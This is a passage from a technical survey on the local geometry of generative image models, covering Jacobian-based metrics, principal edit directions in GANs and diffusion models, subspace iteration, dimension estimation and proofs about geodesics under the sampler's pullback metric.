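| StyleGAN2 | 512 | 221 | 217 | 149 |
| FC6GAN | 4,096 | 282.4 | 101.2 | 90.2 |

The Lanczos runs computed half of the eigenvectors, so computing only the top ten would take at most this long. The advantage is clearest for FC6GAN, which has the longest code. Computing the full matrix was also practical for the other models.

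### A few strong directions

Wang and Ponce sampled 100 to 1,000 codes per GAN and computed all the eigenvalues of H at each one. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, and a few dominated. In BigGAN, which generates images of many kinds of object, 10 of the 256 eigenvalues made up 99% of the total.

BigGAN's leading eigenvectors controlled head direction, size and distance. Lower-ranked ones altered the background and shading, or made changes too small to notice easily.

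Training seems to produce much of this unevenness. In the trained BigGAN, later layers also strongly stretched the directions that the first layers stretched most, so the effects multiplied. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, this alignment disappeared. Most of the shuffled GANs had smaller top eigenvalues and a more even spread.

### Why random directions hide the unevenness

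A researcher who tries random latent directions will see little of this. For a random direction v in n dimensions, the squared rate of image change is

α(v) = vᵀHv / vᵀv = Σ cᵢλᵢ,

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues and cᵢ is the share of v's squared length along eigenvector i. Each share averages 1/n, so α is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce show that

Var(α) = 2/(n + 2) × Var(λ).

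For BigGAN, n = 256 and the factor is 2/258, or about 0.0078. The standard deviation across random directions is therefore 8.8% of the standard deviation among the eigenvalues.

Suppose that 10 of the 256 eigenvalues equal 25.6 and the rest are zero. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is 4.96. Random directions also average 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.44, so most give values between about 0.6 and 1.4. They all appear to change the image at a similar, moderate rate, although 246 of the eigenvectors have no effect on the image. Wang and Ponce call this an "illusion of isotropy", where isotropy means equal behaviour in every direction.

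The illusion can also affect training. StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty meant to even out the rate of image change, but it measures that rate along random directions. Wang and Ponce suggest that this is why the penalty leaves the eigenvalues so uneven.

### How similar the geometry is across a GAN

To compare two codes, Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors uᵢ of the metric at one code and calculated uᵢᵀHuᵢ, where H is the metric at the other. They then correlated these values with the eigenvalues of H, usually after taking logarithms. A correlation of 1 on the log scale means that the two codes share the same strong and weak directions.

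The mean log correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN. StyleGAN has two latent spaces, the input space Z and the mapping network's output space W. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.89 in W. The main text gives 0.64 to 0.73 for Z, although the appendix lists a slightly lower value for one model.

| Latent space | Dimension | Eigenvalues making up 99% of the total | Mean correlation, log scale | Mean correlation, linear scale |
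|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC6GAN | 4,096 | 297 | 0.984 | 0.600 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 0.934 | 0.658 |
| PGGAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 0.928 | 0.861 |
| StyleGAN faces, Z | 512 | 12 | 0.638 | 0.376 |
| StyleGAN2 faces at 512 pixels, Z | 512 | 7 | 0.616 | 0.769 |
| StyleGAN2 faces at 512 pixels, W | 512 | 153 | 0.891 | 0.838 |

The two scales emphasise different directions. On the log scale, the many weak directions count as much as the few strong ones, and small misalignments show up clearly. If a weak eigenvector tilts by 1% towards a direction with an eigenvalue a million times larger, the value measured along it rises about a hundredfold. A high log correlation is therefore good evidence that different codes share their weak directions.

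BigGAN and FC6GAN do much worse on the linear scale, which the largest eigenvalues dominate. Their strongest directions probably mix or change order from one latent code to another, even though they stay within roughly the same subspace.

Another weakness of the correlation is that it is undefined when a metric stretches every direction equally, even if the metric is identical everywhere. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that a more even metric tends to score lower, which makes comparisons between GANs unreliable.

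Wang and Ponce averaged the metrics from different latent codes and used the result to guide a search for images that strongly activate chosen units in AlexNet, an image classifier. In FC6GAN, they cut the search space from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the maximum activation, so one set of 500 directions was enough for this task throughout the space.

They also used the average metric's eigenvectors as new coordinates when searching for the code of a given image. For ImageNet photographs and BigGAN, this reduced the final LPIPS distance from 0.189 to 0.162. For celebrity photographs and a StyleGAN model, the distance fell only from 0.344 to 0.334. When the targets were PGGAN's own images, the new coordinates worsened the distance from 0.027 to 0.045.

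### What people saw

Wang and Ponce then asked 185 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge changes in images from four GANs. They compared the ten leading eigenvectors, the last ten, and random directions perpendicular to the leading 15. In each trial, a participant saw five images altered along the same direction. Participants who noticed a change estimated its size, described what the images had in common, and rated how similar the five changes were and how difficult they were to describe.

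| Measure | Leading eigenvectors | Random directions outside the leading 15 | Last eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Size of change, 0–100% | 70.3 | 66.8 | 61.5 |
| Similarity across images, 1–9 | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of description, 1–9 | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The metric predicted visible change well. Participants saw the largest changes along the leading eigenvectors, even though steps in those directions were 5 to 10 times shorter. They also rated these changes as more consistent across images than changes along random directions, but by only 0.3 points on a nine-point scale (P = 0.006).

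However, the leading eigenvectors were no easier to describe than the random directions (P = 0.5), though both were easier to describe than the last eigenvectors. A random direction outside the leading 15 mixes hundreds of eigenvectors, so its effect should have been harder to describe if each eigenvector isolated a single, nameable property. The study therefore supports using the metric to find visible changes, but not the idea that each leading eigenvector corresponds to one human concept.

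Peebles and colleagues trained a set of BigGAN directions to have independent effects and labelled some of them as interpretable. Wang and Ponce found that all but one of the labelled directions had over 95% of their squared length within the ten leading dimensions of the metric, compared with an average of about 10% for directions without a clear meaning. However, the interpretable directions did not always line up with individual eigenvectors.

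### GANSpace and SeFa

Two simpler methods find similar directions without computing the metric. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they converted a million random inputs into W codes and ran PCA on the codes. This took about two minutes on a desktop computer because only the small mapping network had to run.

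BigGAN has no W space, so GANSpace applies PCA to the activations of its first linear layer. It then uses linear regression to find the input directions that best match the components. The whole process took about an hour and a half.

In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 of 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance in W. Across the models studied, only the first 20 components caused large changes in viewpoint and layout. In a model of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly constant while the cat and background changed. Fixing eight random directions instead let almost everything change.

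The components often changed several properties at once. One turned the head and changed the apparent gender, but applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Making a car look sportier also tended to put it on an open road, which Härkönen and colleagues attribute to the backgrounds used in marketing photographs.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, removed the sampling altogether. Their method, SeFa, uses the weights of the first transformation that acts on the code,

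y = Az + b.

Moving the code by n changes y by An, regardless of the starting code. SeFa finds the unit vectors n that maximise ‖An‖², which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. This takes less than a second per model. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately PCA on the weights, since the two differ mainly in how they normalise A.

In tests on StyleGAN faces, users preferred SeFa's edits to GANSpace's by 59% to 41%. But SeFa failed to find a separate direction for eyeglasses, and the direction that best matched them also changed age and gender. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation for a method that looks for large changes. Any method that ranks directions by the size of their effect, including one based on the full metric, can miss small but meaningful properties.

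#### How the metric explains both methods

If the code enters the network only through A, the Jacobian is J = RA, where R is the Jacobian of everything after the first transformation. The metric is then

JᵀJ = AᵀRᵀRA.

SeFa leaves out RᵀR. Its answer would be exact if the later layers stretched every direction equally, which they do not. But in the GANs Wang and Ponce examined, later layers tended to amplify the same directions as early ones, so the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA were still a good guide to the main directions of change.

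GANSpace finds directions in the map's output by applying PCA to activations. If z moves by a small Gaussian step from one code, the covariance of the activations is proportional to JJᵀ, where J is now the Jacobian from the code to those activations. The principal components are therefore the left singular vectors of J, which are the directions in which the activations change when the code moves along the metric's eigenvectors. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this for small steps around a single code. GANSpace samples the whole space, so the match is only approximate. It also measures variation in W or in an early layer, and a direction with high variance there may not change the image much.

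### Where one set of directions fails

GANSpace and SeFa apply the same directions at every latent code. When Choi and colleagues moved StyleGAN2 codes a long distance through W (12 units), both methods produced badly degraded images. They argue that the straight paths had left the region of W where the mapping network places codes.

An alternative, Local Basis, computes the Jacobian of the mapping network at each code and uses its left singular vectors as directions. Because the mapping network is small, this takes about 0.05 seconds on a consumer graphics card, whereas an earlier method based on the Jacobian of the entire generator took hours per image. Local Basis kept image quality much higher over long distances in latent space, and recomputing the directions along the way improved it further.

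Choi and colleagues also measured the angles between the leading subspaces at 1,000 pairs of codes. The subspaces were close together at neighbouring codes and much further apart at random codes, though still closer than unrelated subspaces. They conclude that W is "globally warped" and that a fixed set of directions can capture only part of its structure.

This is compatible with the high correlations Wang and Ponce found in W, because Choi and colleagues measured how the mapping network spreads codes through W, while Wang and Ponce measured how the image responds to movement in W. Warping by the mapping network should appear in the metric for Z, which covers both the mapping and the image synthesis, and Wang and Ponce's log correlations were lower in Z.

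One compromise is to average the local results. *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* (2022) finds the subspace that is closest on average to the local subspaces at many latent codes. This gives a better-founded global basis, but the averaging removes the differences between the local subspaces.

#### Directions for one part of an image

A global direction can also fail by changing too much of the picture. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, computed JᵀJ separately for the pixels inside and outside a chosen region, such as the eyes. They split each matrix into a low-rank part, which has only a few nonzero eigenvalues, and a sparse remainder that they treated as noise. If v is a leading direction for the region and the columns of B₁ are the leading directions for the rest of the image, the edit follows

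p = (I − B₁B₁ᵀ)v.

This removes the part of v that would noticeably change the surroundings. When closing a mouth in StyleGAN2 faces, it cut the average squared pixel change outside the mouth from 0.00063 to 0.00020. The reduction was smaller for closing eyes, from 0.0014 to 0.00099.

The directions came from a single image but also worked on others. When applied to 10,000 faces with open eyes or open mouths, they closed the eyes or mouth in about 90% of cases. This is further evidence that the geometry is similar across latent codes, at least for aligned portraits. Control was coarse, since the method tended to close both eyes and could rarely close just one.

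The split into low-rank and sparse parts is harder to justify. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) varied the setting that controls the split and found that the estimated rank kept falling until the supposed noise was more than half the size of the original matrix. The edits can still work, but the rank is not a reliable count of the region's properties.

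### How far this carries over to later models

The computations carry over well to newer generators. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) uses a similar matrix-free method to find the largest singular values of a latent diffusion model's decoder. In *JIVE*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) timed one multiplication by JᵀJ in FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model whose latent grid has 65,536 numbers for a 512×512 image. It took 1.3 seconds on an A100 data-centre processor, about four times as long as one pass through the network. Their Jacobian covers a one-step prediction of the final latent grid, not the whole sampling process.

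The evidence for a few dominant directions is more mixed. In FLUX.1-schnell, changing the starting noise within a four-dimensional leading subspace made the images for a given prompt more varied, though it lowered their quality. But *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) found that the Jacobian of a diffusion model's denoising prediction was low-rank only at intermediate noise levels, and nearly full-rank close to pure noise or a clean image.

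The evidence that the geometry is similar everywhere is weaker. Liang and colleagues found that the strongest direction within their random subspaces rotated between neighbouring codes, and rotated faster when the model produced implausible images. Zhang and colleagues compute new directions for every image, so their results do not show whether one set would work for all images.

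## Measuring local geometry in diffusion models

The metric in a GAN depends only on the latent code, while in a diffusion model it also depends on the denoising step and, in text-to-image systems, on the prompt. A diffusion model's latent code is as large as the data it denoises, so the full metric can be too large to store even at one point. *SCALEX* (2025) cites the iterative structure and multiple conditioning inputs as reasons meaningful directions are harder to find in diffusion models.

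Researchers have mostly responded to scalability limits by measuring less of the local geometry. Some look for the leading directions at a single denoising step, while others summarize the geometry at each point in a few numbers.

### From the noisy image to the bottleneck

Park and colleagues measured how the bottleneck activations of a U-Net respond to changes in the noisy image. They built on *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, in which Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed using these activations as a latent space, called h-space. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues explain in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that a shift in h-space has the same meaning for different images, that its length controls the strength of the edit, and that shifts can be added together.

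Haas and colleagues also estimated a smile direction in both the bottleneck and the starting noise by averaging the differences between smiling and non-smiling faces. A few labelled examples were enough in the bottleneck, but the starting noise needed more than 200 for a similar result.

Let f be the first half of one U-Net pass, which maps the noisy image x to the bottleneck activations, and let J be its Jacobian. A small change v in the noisy image moves the bottleneck activations by about Jv, so the pullback metric is again JᵀJ. This metric is useful only if Euclidean distance between bottleneck activations is meaningful. Park and colleagues assume that it is, based on the orderly behaviour that Kwon and colleagues observed. Using the bottleneck also avoids the pullback metric of the whole deterministic sampler, which Karczewski and colleagues later proved uninformative about shortest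 paths.

In the face model that Haas and colleagues used, the noisy image has 196,608 numbers, and the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 32,768 numbers. The Jacobian from noisy image to bottleneck has 6.4 billion entries and takes up 26 GB. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) first shrank the bottleneck output by summing each channel over all positions. This would leave only 512 numbers in this model, but it discards information about where in the picture a change occurs. Their later paper kept the full bottleneck and adopted a matrix-free algorithm from Haas and colleagues.

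### Subspace iteration

The algorithm finds the n leading directions together:

1. Draw n random directions and make them perpendicular, with length one.
2. Compute Jv for each direction v with a forward product.
3. Multiply each result by Jᵀ with a backward product, which gives JᵀJv.
4. Use a singular value decomposition to find n perpendicular unit directions that span the results, and return to step 2.

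The directions approach the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ, much as in power iteration, and step 4 stops them from all converging on the same one. Unlike Lanczos iteration, the algorithm carries only the current directions from one round to the next.

In a search for n directions, each round multiplies the error in direction k by roughly (σₙ₊₁/σₖ)², where the σ's are the stretch factors in descending order. If n is 50 and the 51st factor is 90% of the 50th, about 8% of the initial error in the 50th direction remains after 12 rounds. The strongest directions usually converge much faster.

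Park and colleagues' published code runs 12 to 100 rounds by default. Finding fifty directions therefore takes 600 to 5,000 forward products and as many backward products. Building the face model's full Jacobian would take 32,768 backward products and more memory than the 24 GB on the consumer graphics card they used, an RTX 3090.

| Directions | Time per point on one RTX 3090 | Time for 60,000 points |
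|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2.5 seconds | 1.7 days |
| 3 | 10 seconds | 6.9 days |
| 50 | 3–4 minutes | 125–167 days |

Lobashev and colleagues generated 60,000 images for each of their planes. At 3.5 minutes per point, finding fifty directions at that many points would take one card 210,000 minutes, or about 146 days. The points are independent, so 146 cards could finish in a day. But this is for only one denoising step, and 50 steps would take one card 20 years.

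### What the directions change

To edit a photograph, Park and colleagues first run the deterministic sampler backward to find a starting noise that reproduces it. They denoise to a chosen step, change the noisy image once, and let the sampler finish. Adding a direction v directly sometimes gave noisy pictures, so they instead added a multiple of

ε(x + v) − ε(x),

where ε is the network's noise prediction. This gave cleaner results, although they don't know why.

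Edits at the first and noisiest step, T, changed broad properties such as age or species. Edits at 0.6T, later in the process, changed details such as nose colour and facial expression. The directions also shifted from smooth, large-scale patterns to finer ones, which fits the usual view that diffusion models determine the layout of an image before its details.

Moving along random directions badly distorted the images. But when Park and colleagues projected a random direction onto the subspace spanned by the fifty leading directions, it produced a recognisable change, such as a new pose, without the distortion. This suggests that the subspace matters more than the individual directions, though the evidence consists of example images.

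Haas and colleagues applied the same algorithm to the second half of the U-Net, from the bottleneck to the predicted noise. They held the noisy image fixed, so the skip connections contributed no change to the output, and the predicted clean image was a linear function of the predicted noise. The same bottleneck directions therefore have the largest effect on both.

These directions opened and closed eyes and mouths or raised eyebrows. PCA on the bottleneck activations of many images mostly found broader changes, such as pose, age and gender. A direction found on one face usually had a similar effect on other faces. Both methods gave less interpretable directions for churches and bedrooms. As with GANs, someone has to look at the results to name each direction, which *SCALEX* identifies as an obstacle to large-scale analysis.

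### Moving a direction to another image

A leading direction at one noisy image may not be a leading direction at another, so Park and colleagues transfer it through the bottleneck. They compute the change Jv that the direction v causes in the bottleneck, project that change onto the fifty leading bottleneck directions of the second image, and find the change in the second noisy image that produces the projected change.

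On a curved surface, moving a direction from one point to another while preserving it as far as possible generally takes many small steps. Park and colleagues treat the bottleneck space as flat, so they need only one projection. The second image's own fifty directions must still be computed, but a person doesn't have to inspect them again.

Transfer worked well at step T and less well at 0.6T. To find out why, Park and colleagues compared the fifty-dimensional subspaces of bottleneck directions, using the distance

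√(θ₁² + … + θ₅₀²),

where the θ's are the angles between the two subspaces. The distance is zero for identical subspaces and 11.1 for completely perpendicular ones. Among 15 images, the subspaces were most similar at step T and moved apart as denoising continued.

In an earlier paper, Park and colleagues found a related pattern in the sizes of the eigenvalues. Near step T, a few directions had much larger eigenvalues than the rest, while at later steps the eigenvalues were more even. They averaged matching directions from different images to get global ones, and warned that this becomes difficult when no small group of directions stands out. Subspace iteration also converges more slowly in that case.

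Whether one basis works for several denoising steps depends on the training data. Models trained on flowers or on aligned faces, which have the eyes and mouth in roughly the same place in every picture, had similar subspaces throughout denoising. The subspaces of a model trained on ImageNet changed much more from step to step. Reusing a basis from one step may therefore work in a specialised face model, but it is much less likely to work in a general image generator.

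Prompts change the geometry too. Park and colleagues used 50 image captions as prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that similar captions gave similar subspaces, especially early in denoising. The differences between the prompts' subspaces began to shrink at around 0.7T. With the prompt "lion", all the leading directions they show made the picture more lion-like, so these directions reflect the prompt as much as the image.

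#### Failure cases

Adding a beard to a woman's face also changed the apparent gender, which Park and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of bearded women in the training data. In Stable Diffusion, some directions caused sudden changes instead of gradual ones. Edits at step T were especially unstable, except in landscapes without a main object. This limits the use of shared directions, because the subspaces of different images were most similar at step T.

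When directions were computed with a prompt, changing a pose could change the subject's identity, and edits could alter the background. Turning a giraffe into a tiger worked poorly because the directions amplify or weaken patterns already in the noisy image, so they cannot easily produce a very different shape.

### Scaling, rank and complexity

A few numbers per point may be more practical than a set of directions for comparing many images. *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?* (Humayun, Amara et al., 2024) defines three such numbers. It starts from networks made of linear operations and piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. These networks divide the latent space into regions. Within each region, the output for a latent vector z is Az + b, where the matrix A is fixed and equals the Jacobian.

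The first number, local scaling, measures how much the network expands volume. It is

ψ = Σ log σᵢ,

where the sum includes only the nonzero stretch factors. The second, local rank, measures how many directions contribute substantially:

ν = exp(−Σ αᵢ log αᵢ), with αᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ.

If m factors are equal and the rest are zero, ν is m. The third measure, local complexity, is the number of linear regions that intersect a small neighbourhood of the code. Humayun and colleagues use it instead of second derivatives, which take too much computation in large models.

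The formulas for scaling (ψ) and rank (ν) also work for smooth maps such as the saddle. At (1, 0), its stretch factors are √5 and 1, so ψ is 0.80 and ν is 1.86. At (1, 1), they are 3 and 1, so ψ rises to 1.10 and ν falls to 1.75. The map expands more at the second point, but a larger share of the expansion is in one direction.

Local scaling can also indicate how likely an output is. If the codes are spread uniformly and different codes always give different outputs, the density of outputs is proportional to e^(−ψ). Outputs near (1, 1) on the saddle are then about 25% less dense than those near (1, 0). Real latent codes are rarely spread uniformly, so high scaling alone does not prove that an image is unlikely under a large model.

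Humayun and colleagues studied small diffusion models, a diffusion transformer and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that the three measures of local geometry were related to the visual appeal and diversity of images and to memorisation of training data. The geometry also differed between latent codes on and off the learned image manifold.

They then trained a network to predict the local scaling of Stable Diffusion's decoder and used it to steer denoising. Steering towards higher scaling added background elements and drew attention away from the subject, while steering towards lower scaling simplified the picture. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the network may have learned a related property such as texture. The scaling also came from the decoder, which turns a finished latent grid into pixels, so it shows little about how denoising determined the content.

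Counting linear regions is less exact in diffusion models than in a ReLU network. Attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so a network that contains them is not piecewise linear.

### Rotation of the strongest direction

Liang and colleagues used their random subspaces to study the entire sampling process of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They measured local scaling within each subspace. They also use the name "local complexity", but for a different quantity: how quickly the strongest direction in the subspace, v₁, turns as the code moves. It is the average of

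‖v₁(z) − v₁(z′)‖ / ‖z − z′‖

over neighbouring codes z′.

They wanted to know whether this rotation helps the model produce detail. They calculated how each image changes along v₁, applied a filter that responds to edges and fine texture, and used the variance of the result as a detail score. They then compared ordinary prompts with implausible ones, such as a chicken with teeth or a melting chair. The correlations below are averages over repeated samples of 500 images for each kind of prompt.

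| Rank correlation in Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Ordinary prompts | Implausible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and detail score | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Local scaling and detail score | 0.84 | 0.82 |

In FLUX.1, rotation's correlation with detail fell by 40%, and scaling's fell by 5.7%. Liang and colleagues call this pattern "geometric decoupling" and interpret it to mean that rotation no longer encodes detail when a prompt contains a contradiction.

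The drop in correlation appears in both models, but the paper's other claims are less consistent. It reports an "abnormal surge" in scaling and rotation for implausible prompts. Yet in a test on 1,000 images, an implausible image had higher scaling than an ordinary one only 19.9% of the time and faster rotation 42.7% of the time. Both figures would be above 50% if the quantities usually rose.

In the same test, the ratio of rotation to detail score was higher for the implausible image 81.6% of the time, which the paper presents as a way to detect failures. But low scaling alone would identify the implausible image 80.1% of the time. It is also unclear why the ratio rises, because the paper reports elsewhere that the median detail score increases from 159 to 253 for implausible prompts. Different sets of images might explain the conflict, but the paper doesn't address it.

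According to the appendix, the heat maps show the overall size of the Jacobian at each pixel. They therefore identify sensitive parts of the picture, not places where v₁ turns quickly, although Liang and colleagues say they show extreme curvature at features such as the chicken's teeth. Fast rotation is also ambiguous, because when the two largest eigenvalues are close, a tiny change in the metric can turn the leading direction a long way.

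They also moved between pairs of starting noises in 20 small steps and traced how the final latent grid changed. The paths were 18% longer with implausible prompts, but the largest single jump was bigger in only 57% of pairs. Some prompts never produced the intended anomaly. When prompted for water flowing upwards, the models often drew ordinary water, and the geometry stayed normal.

### What a random subspace can miss

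Because a random subspace contains so little of any particular latent direction, it can hide even a strong one. Suppose that a researcher samples 20 random directions in a 16,384-dimensional latent space, and that one latent direction has a stretch factor of 10 while all the others have a factor of 1. The largest eigenvalue of the full metric is 100. Within the random subspace, the largest eigenvalue is on average

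1 + 99 × 20/16,384 ≈ 1.12,

which corresponds to a stretch factor of 1.06. The subspace would therefore look almost even, although one direction changes the output ten times as much as any other. Subspace iteration would find that direction easily, because each round multiplies its share of a vector by 100 relative to the rest.

If one direction outweighs all the others combined, it appears in the subspace, but only as a projection. The subspace's top direction is then typically about 88 degrees from the true one, and a step along it produces only about 3.5% of the change that an equal step along the true direction would.

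Liang and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue made up 58–60% of the total within their subspaces, and the top two made up 72–74%. This is good evidence that the full metric is uneven, since an even metric would have given every direction a nearly equal share, but it does not identify the strongest latent direction. Working within subspaces affects the rotation measurements less, because the projection of a dominant direction usually turns at about the same rate as the direction itself.

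### Counting dimensions with random vectors

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, estimate the local intrinsic dimension of an image, which is the number of independent ways it can vary while remaining realistic. Their method, FLIPD, uses the score, s. This is the gradient of the log density of noisy data, which a diffusion model learns in order to remove noise. For data with D numbers and a small noise level σ, the estimate is

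D + σ² (tr(∇s) + ‖s‖²).

Here ∇s is the Jacobian of the score, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If data is spread evenly along a straight line in three dimensions, adding noise gives a density that is constant along the line and falls off in the two perpendicular directions. The score at distance y from the line has size y/σ² and points back to the line. The diagonal entries of ∇s are therefore 0, −1/σ² and −1/σ². On the line, s is zero, so the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1, the dimension of a line.

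Computing the trace exactly takes D Jacobian–vector products. Hutchinson's estimate avoids this by drawing a random vector r, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculating rᵀMr. The average over many draws equals the trace of M. For example, let M have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), so its trace is 5, and let each entry of r be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

rᵀMr = 2 + 3 + 2r₁r₂,

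which is 7 when the two signs match and 3 when they differ. The average is 5, but any single draw is off by 2.

Each draw needs only one Jacobian–vector product, followed by a dot product with r. Kamkari and colleagues used one draw per image for 1,600 photographs in the 16,384-dimensional latent space of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This took 0.20 seconds per image, so 60,000 images would take 3.3 hours. The normal bundle estimator, an older method based on diffusion models, needed more than 2.5 hours for a single image.

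The photographs with the highest estimates were visibly more complex than those with the lowest. But if the intrinsic dimension is small compared with 16,384, an estimate from a single random vector with Gaussian entries is typically off by about 180 dimensions, even with a perfect score network. Using random signs instead of Gaussian entries makes the error smaller.

#### Errors on data of known dimension

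Kamkari and colleagues tested FLIPD on synthetic data with known dimensions. They compared it with the normal bundle estimator, with LIDL, which trains several other generative models, and with local PCA, which needs no generative model. The table gives the average error in dimensions.

| Synthetic data | FLIPD | Normal bundle | LIDL | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circle inside a doughnut surface, in 3 dimensions | 0.06 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
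| Parts of dimension 10, 30 and 90, in 100 dimensions | 1.30 | 61.6 | 8.46 | 20.1 |
| Parts of dimension 10, 80 and 200, in 800 dimensions | 14.3 | 715 | 120 | 0.01 |
| Dimension 900, in 1,000 dimensions | 12.8 | 100 | 24.9 | 219 |

FLIPD also ranked the parts correctly in every mixed dataset, including the one where its error was 14.3 dimensions. It had the smallest error of the three model-based methods on all four datasets in the table, but local PCA was far more accurate on two of them.

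FLIPD's estimate of dimension depends on the noise level. At a low level, it correctly gave a thin doughnut's surface two dimensions. At a higher level it gave one, because a thin doughnut looks like a circle from far away. For the synthetic data, the estimates levelled off over a range of noise levels, and an algorithm could choose the level. Automatic selection failed when Kamkari and colleagues used U-Nets on images, so they set the level by hand.

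The estimates for images also depended strongly on the type of network. The rankings were more reliable. Across four sets of small images, their rank correlation with compressed PNG file size was between 0.82 and 0.88. FLIPD is therefore more useful for comparing images within one model than for determining how many dimensions an image has. In Stable Diffusion, the estimate also relies on the encoder preserving the dimension of the set of images, which Kamkari and colleagues did not test.

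Nobody knows the true dimension of a photograph, so it is hard to improve much on such indirect checks. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) argues that geometric measurements in general face the same problem, because synthetic surfaces are too simple and the geometry of real datasets is unknown. It proposes densely sampled datasets with a few controlled dimensions as a middle ground.

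### Generators without a bottleneck

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how a diffusion transformer cuts the latent grid into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens. For a 256×256 image with a 32×32×4 latent grid, 2×2 patches give 256 tokens. The transformer has no bottleneck, so a researcher who wants to repeat Park and colleagues' analysis has to choose which layer to use.

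*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* gives a theoretical reason for choosing the middle-to-deep self-attention layers. Self-attention averages information across tokens, which cancels some of the noise, and successive layers combine more of the image's meaning. These transformers also lack the U-Net's skip connections, so information cannot bypass the chosen layer to reach later ones. But reduced noise does not show that Euclidean distance between activations is meaningful, a question Park and colleagues left open for transformers.

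A U-Net typically receives prompts and class labels at several spatial scales, whereas many diffusion transformers use one vector to adjust activations throughout the network. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that these vectors compress meaning into low-dimensional subspaces. They are therefore a promising place to look for directions, but they describe only the requested content, not the variation that comes from the starting noise.

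Measurements from input to output do not require a bottleneck, so Liang and colleagues could apply theirs to two transformer-based models. Subspace iteration would work in the same way but require more computation. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured in FLUX.1-schnell, twelve rounds with fifty directions would take 13 minutes per image just for a one-step prediction.

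## Proofs and interpolation tests of which geometry is informative

Subspace iteration and random vectors can measure the local geometry of a large diffusion model in seconds or minutes per image, but how useful the result is depends on the metric. For one natural metric, the shortest path between two images is the same whatever the model has learned. Researchers have proposed several alternatives and usually test them by interpolation, which means computing a path between two images and checking whether the images along it look realistic.

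### Why the full sampler gives straight blends

Karczewski and colleagues treat the whole deterministic sampler as a decoder g from starting noise to output, and measure distance between outputs in the ordinary Euclidean way. They prove that every shortest path under the resulting pullback metric decodes to a straight blend of the two images at its ends, a and b:

1. The length of a latent path γ equals the ordinary length of the decoded path g(γ(t)), because ‖Jγ′‖ is the speed at which the output moves.
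2. No path from a to b is shorter than the straight segment (1 − t)a + tb, which has length ‖a − b‖.
3. The sampler is invertible, so each point on the segment comes from exactly one starting noise. Together, these starting noises form a latent path.
4. That latent path has length ‖a − b‖, so it is a geodesic. Any other shortest path must decode to the same segment.

Halfway along the path, the output is the average of the two images, like a double exposure. The same argument works if the path starts from a noisy state at an intermediate step.

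The earlier two-cluster example shows how unhelpful these paths are. There, a tiny interval of starting noise produces the middle half of the gap between the clusters. A geodesic between the clusters moves at constant speed in the output, so it spends half its time in that interval, on outputs the model almost never generates.

### Which assumptions matter

The proof applies only if the decoder can reach every point on the straight segment. A diffusion sampler can, at least in theory, because its noise and its output have the same number of dimensions. A GAN with 512 latent dimensions can produce only images on a low-dimensional surface in image space, and the average of two of its faces is generally not on that surface. On the saddle, likewise, the straight segment from (−3, −3, 0) to (3, −3, 0) has length 6 but leaves the surface, so the geodesic is longer. The proof therefore does not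 apply to the VAE geodesics of Arvanitidis and colleagues or Shao and colleagues.

The blend is straight because the output distance is Euclidean. With a different output distance, the geodesic decodes to the shortest path under that distance, which may be curved. But an invertible decoder can still produce any path, so the curve depends only on the chosen distance, not on the generator. Lobashev and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their paths within a plane of starting noise, which can produce only a two-dimensional set of images.

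In a latent diffusion model, the "images" in the proof are autoencoder codes. If distance is measured in pixels instead, the output has more dimensions than the code, so the decoder cannot produce most straight blends between images. However, the shortest path then depends only on the decoder, because the denoising part is still invertible and, as before, does not affect the path.

The proof also requires the full decoder, so it does not apply to the metric that Park and colleagues pulled back from the U-Net's bottleneck. A shortest path under that metric need not decode to a blend of images, but this does not show that the metric is informative.

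The full sampler's pullback metric has no intrinsic curvature and its geodesics are uninformative, but its eigenvectors still show which changes to the starting noise alter the image most. For example, the stretch factors that Liang and colleagues measured closely tracked the amount of detail in the image. Karczewski and colleagues therefore go further than the proof when they call the metric "practically useless".

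### Noise level as an extra coordinate

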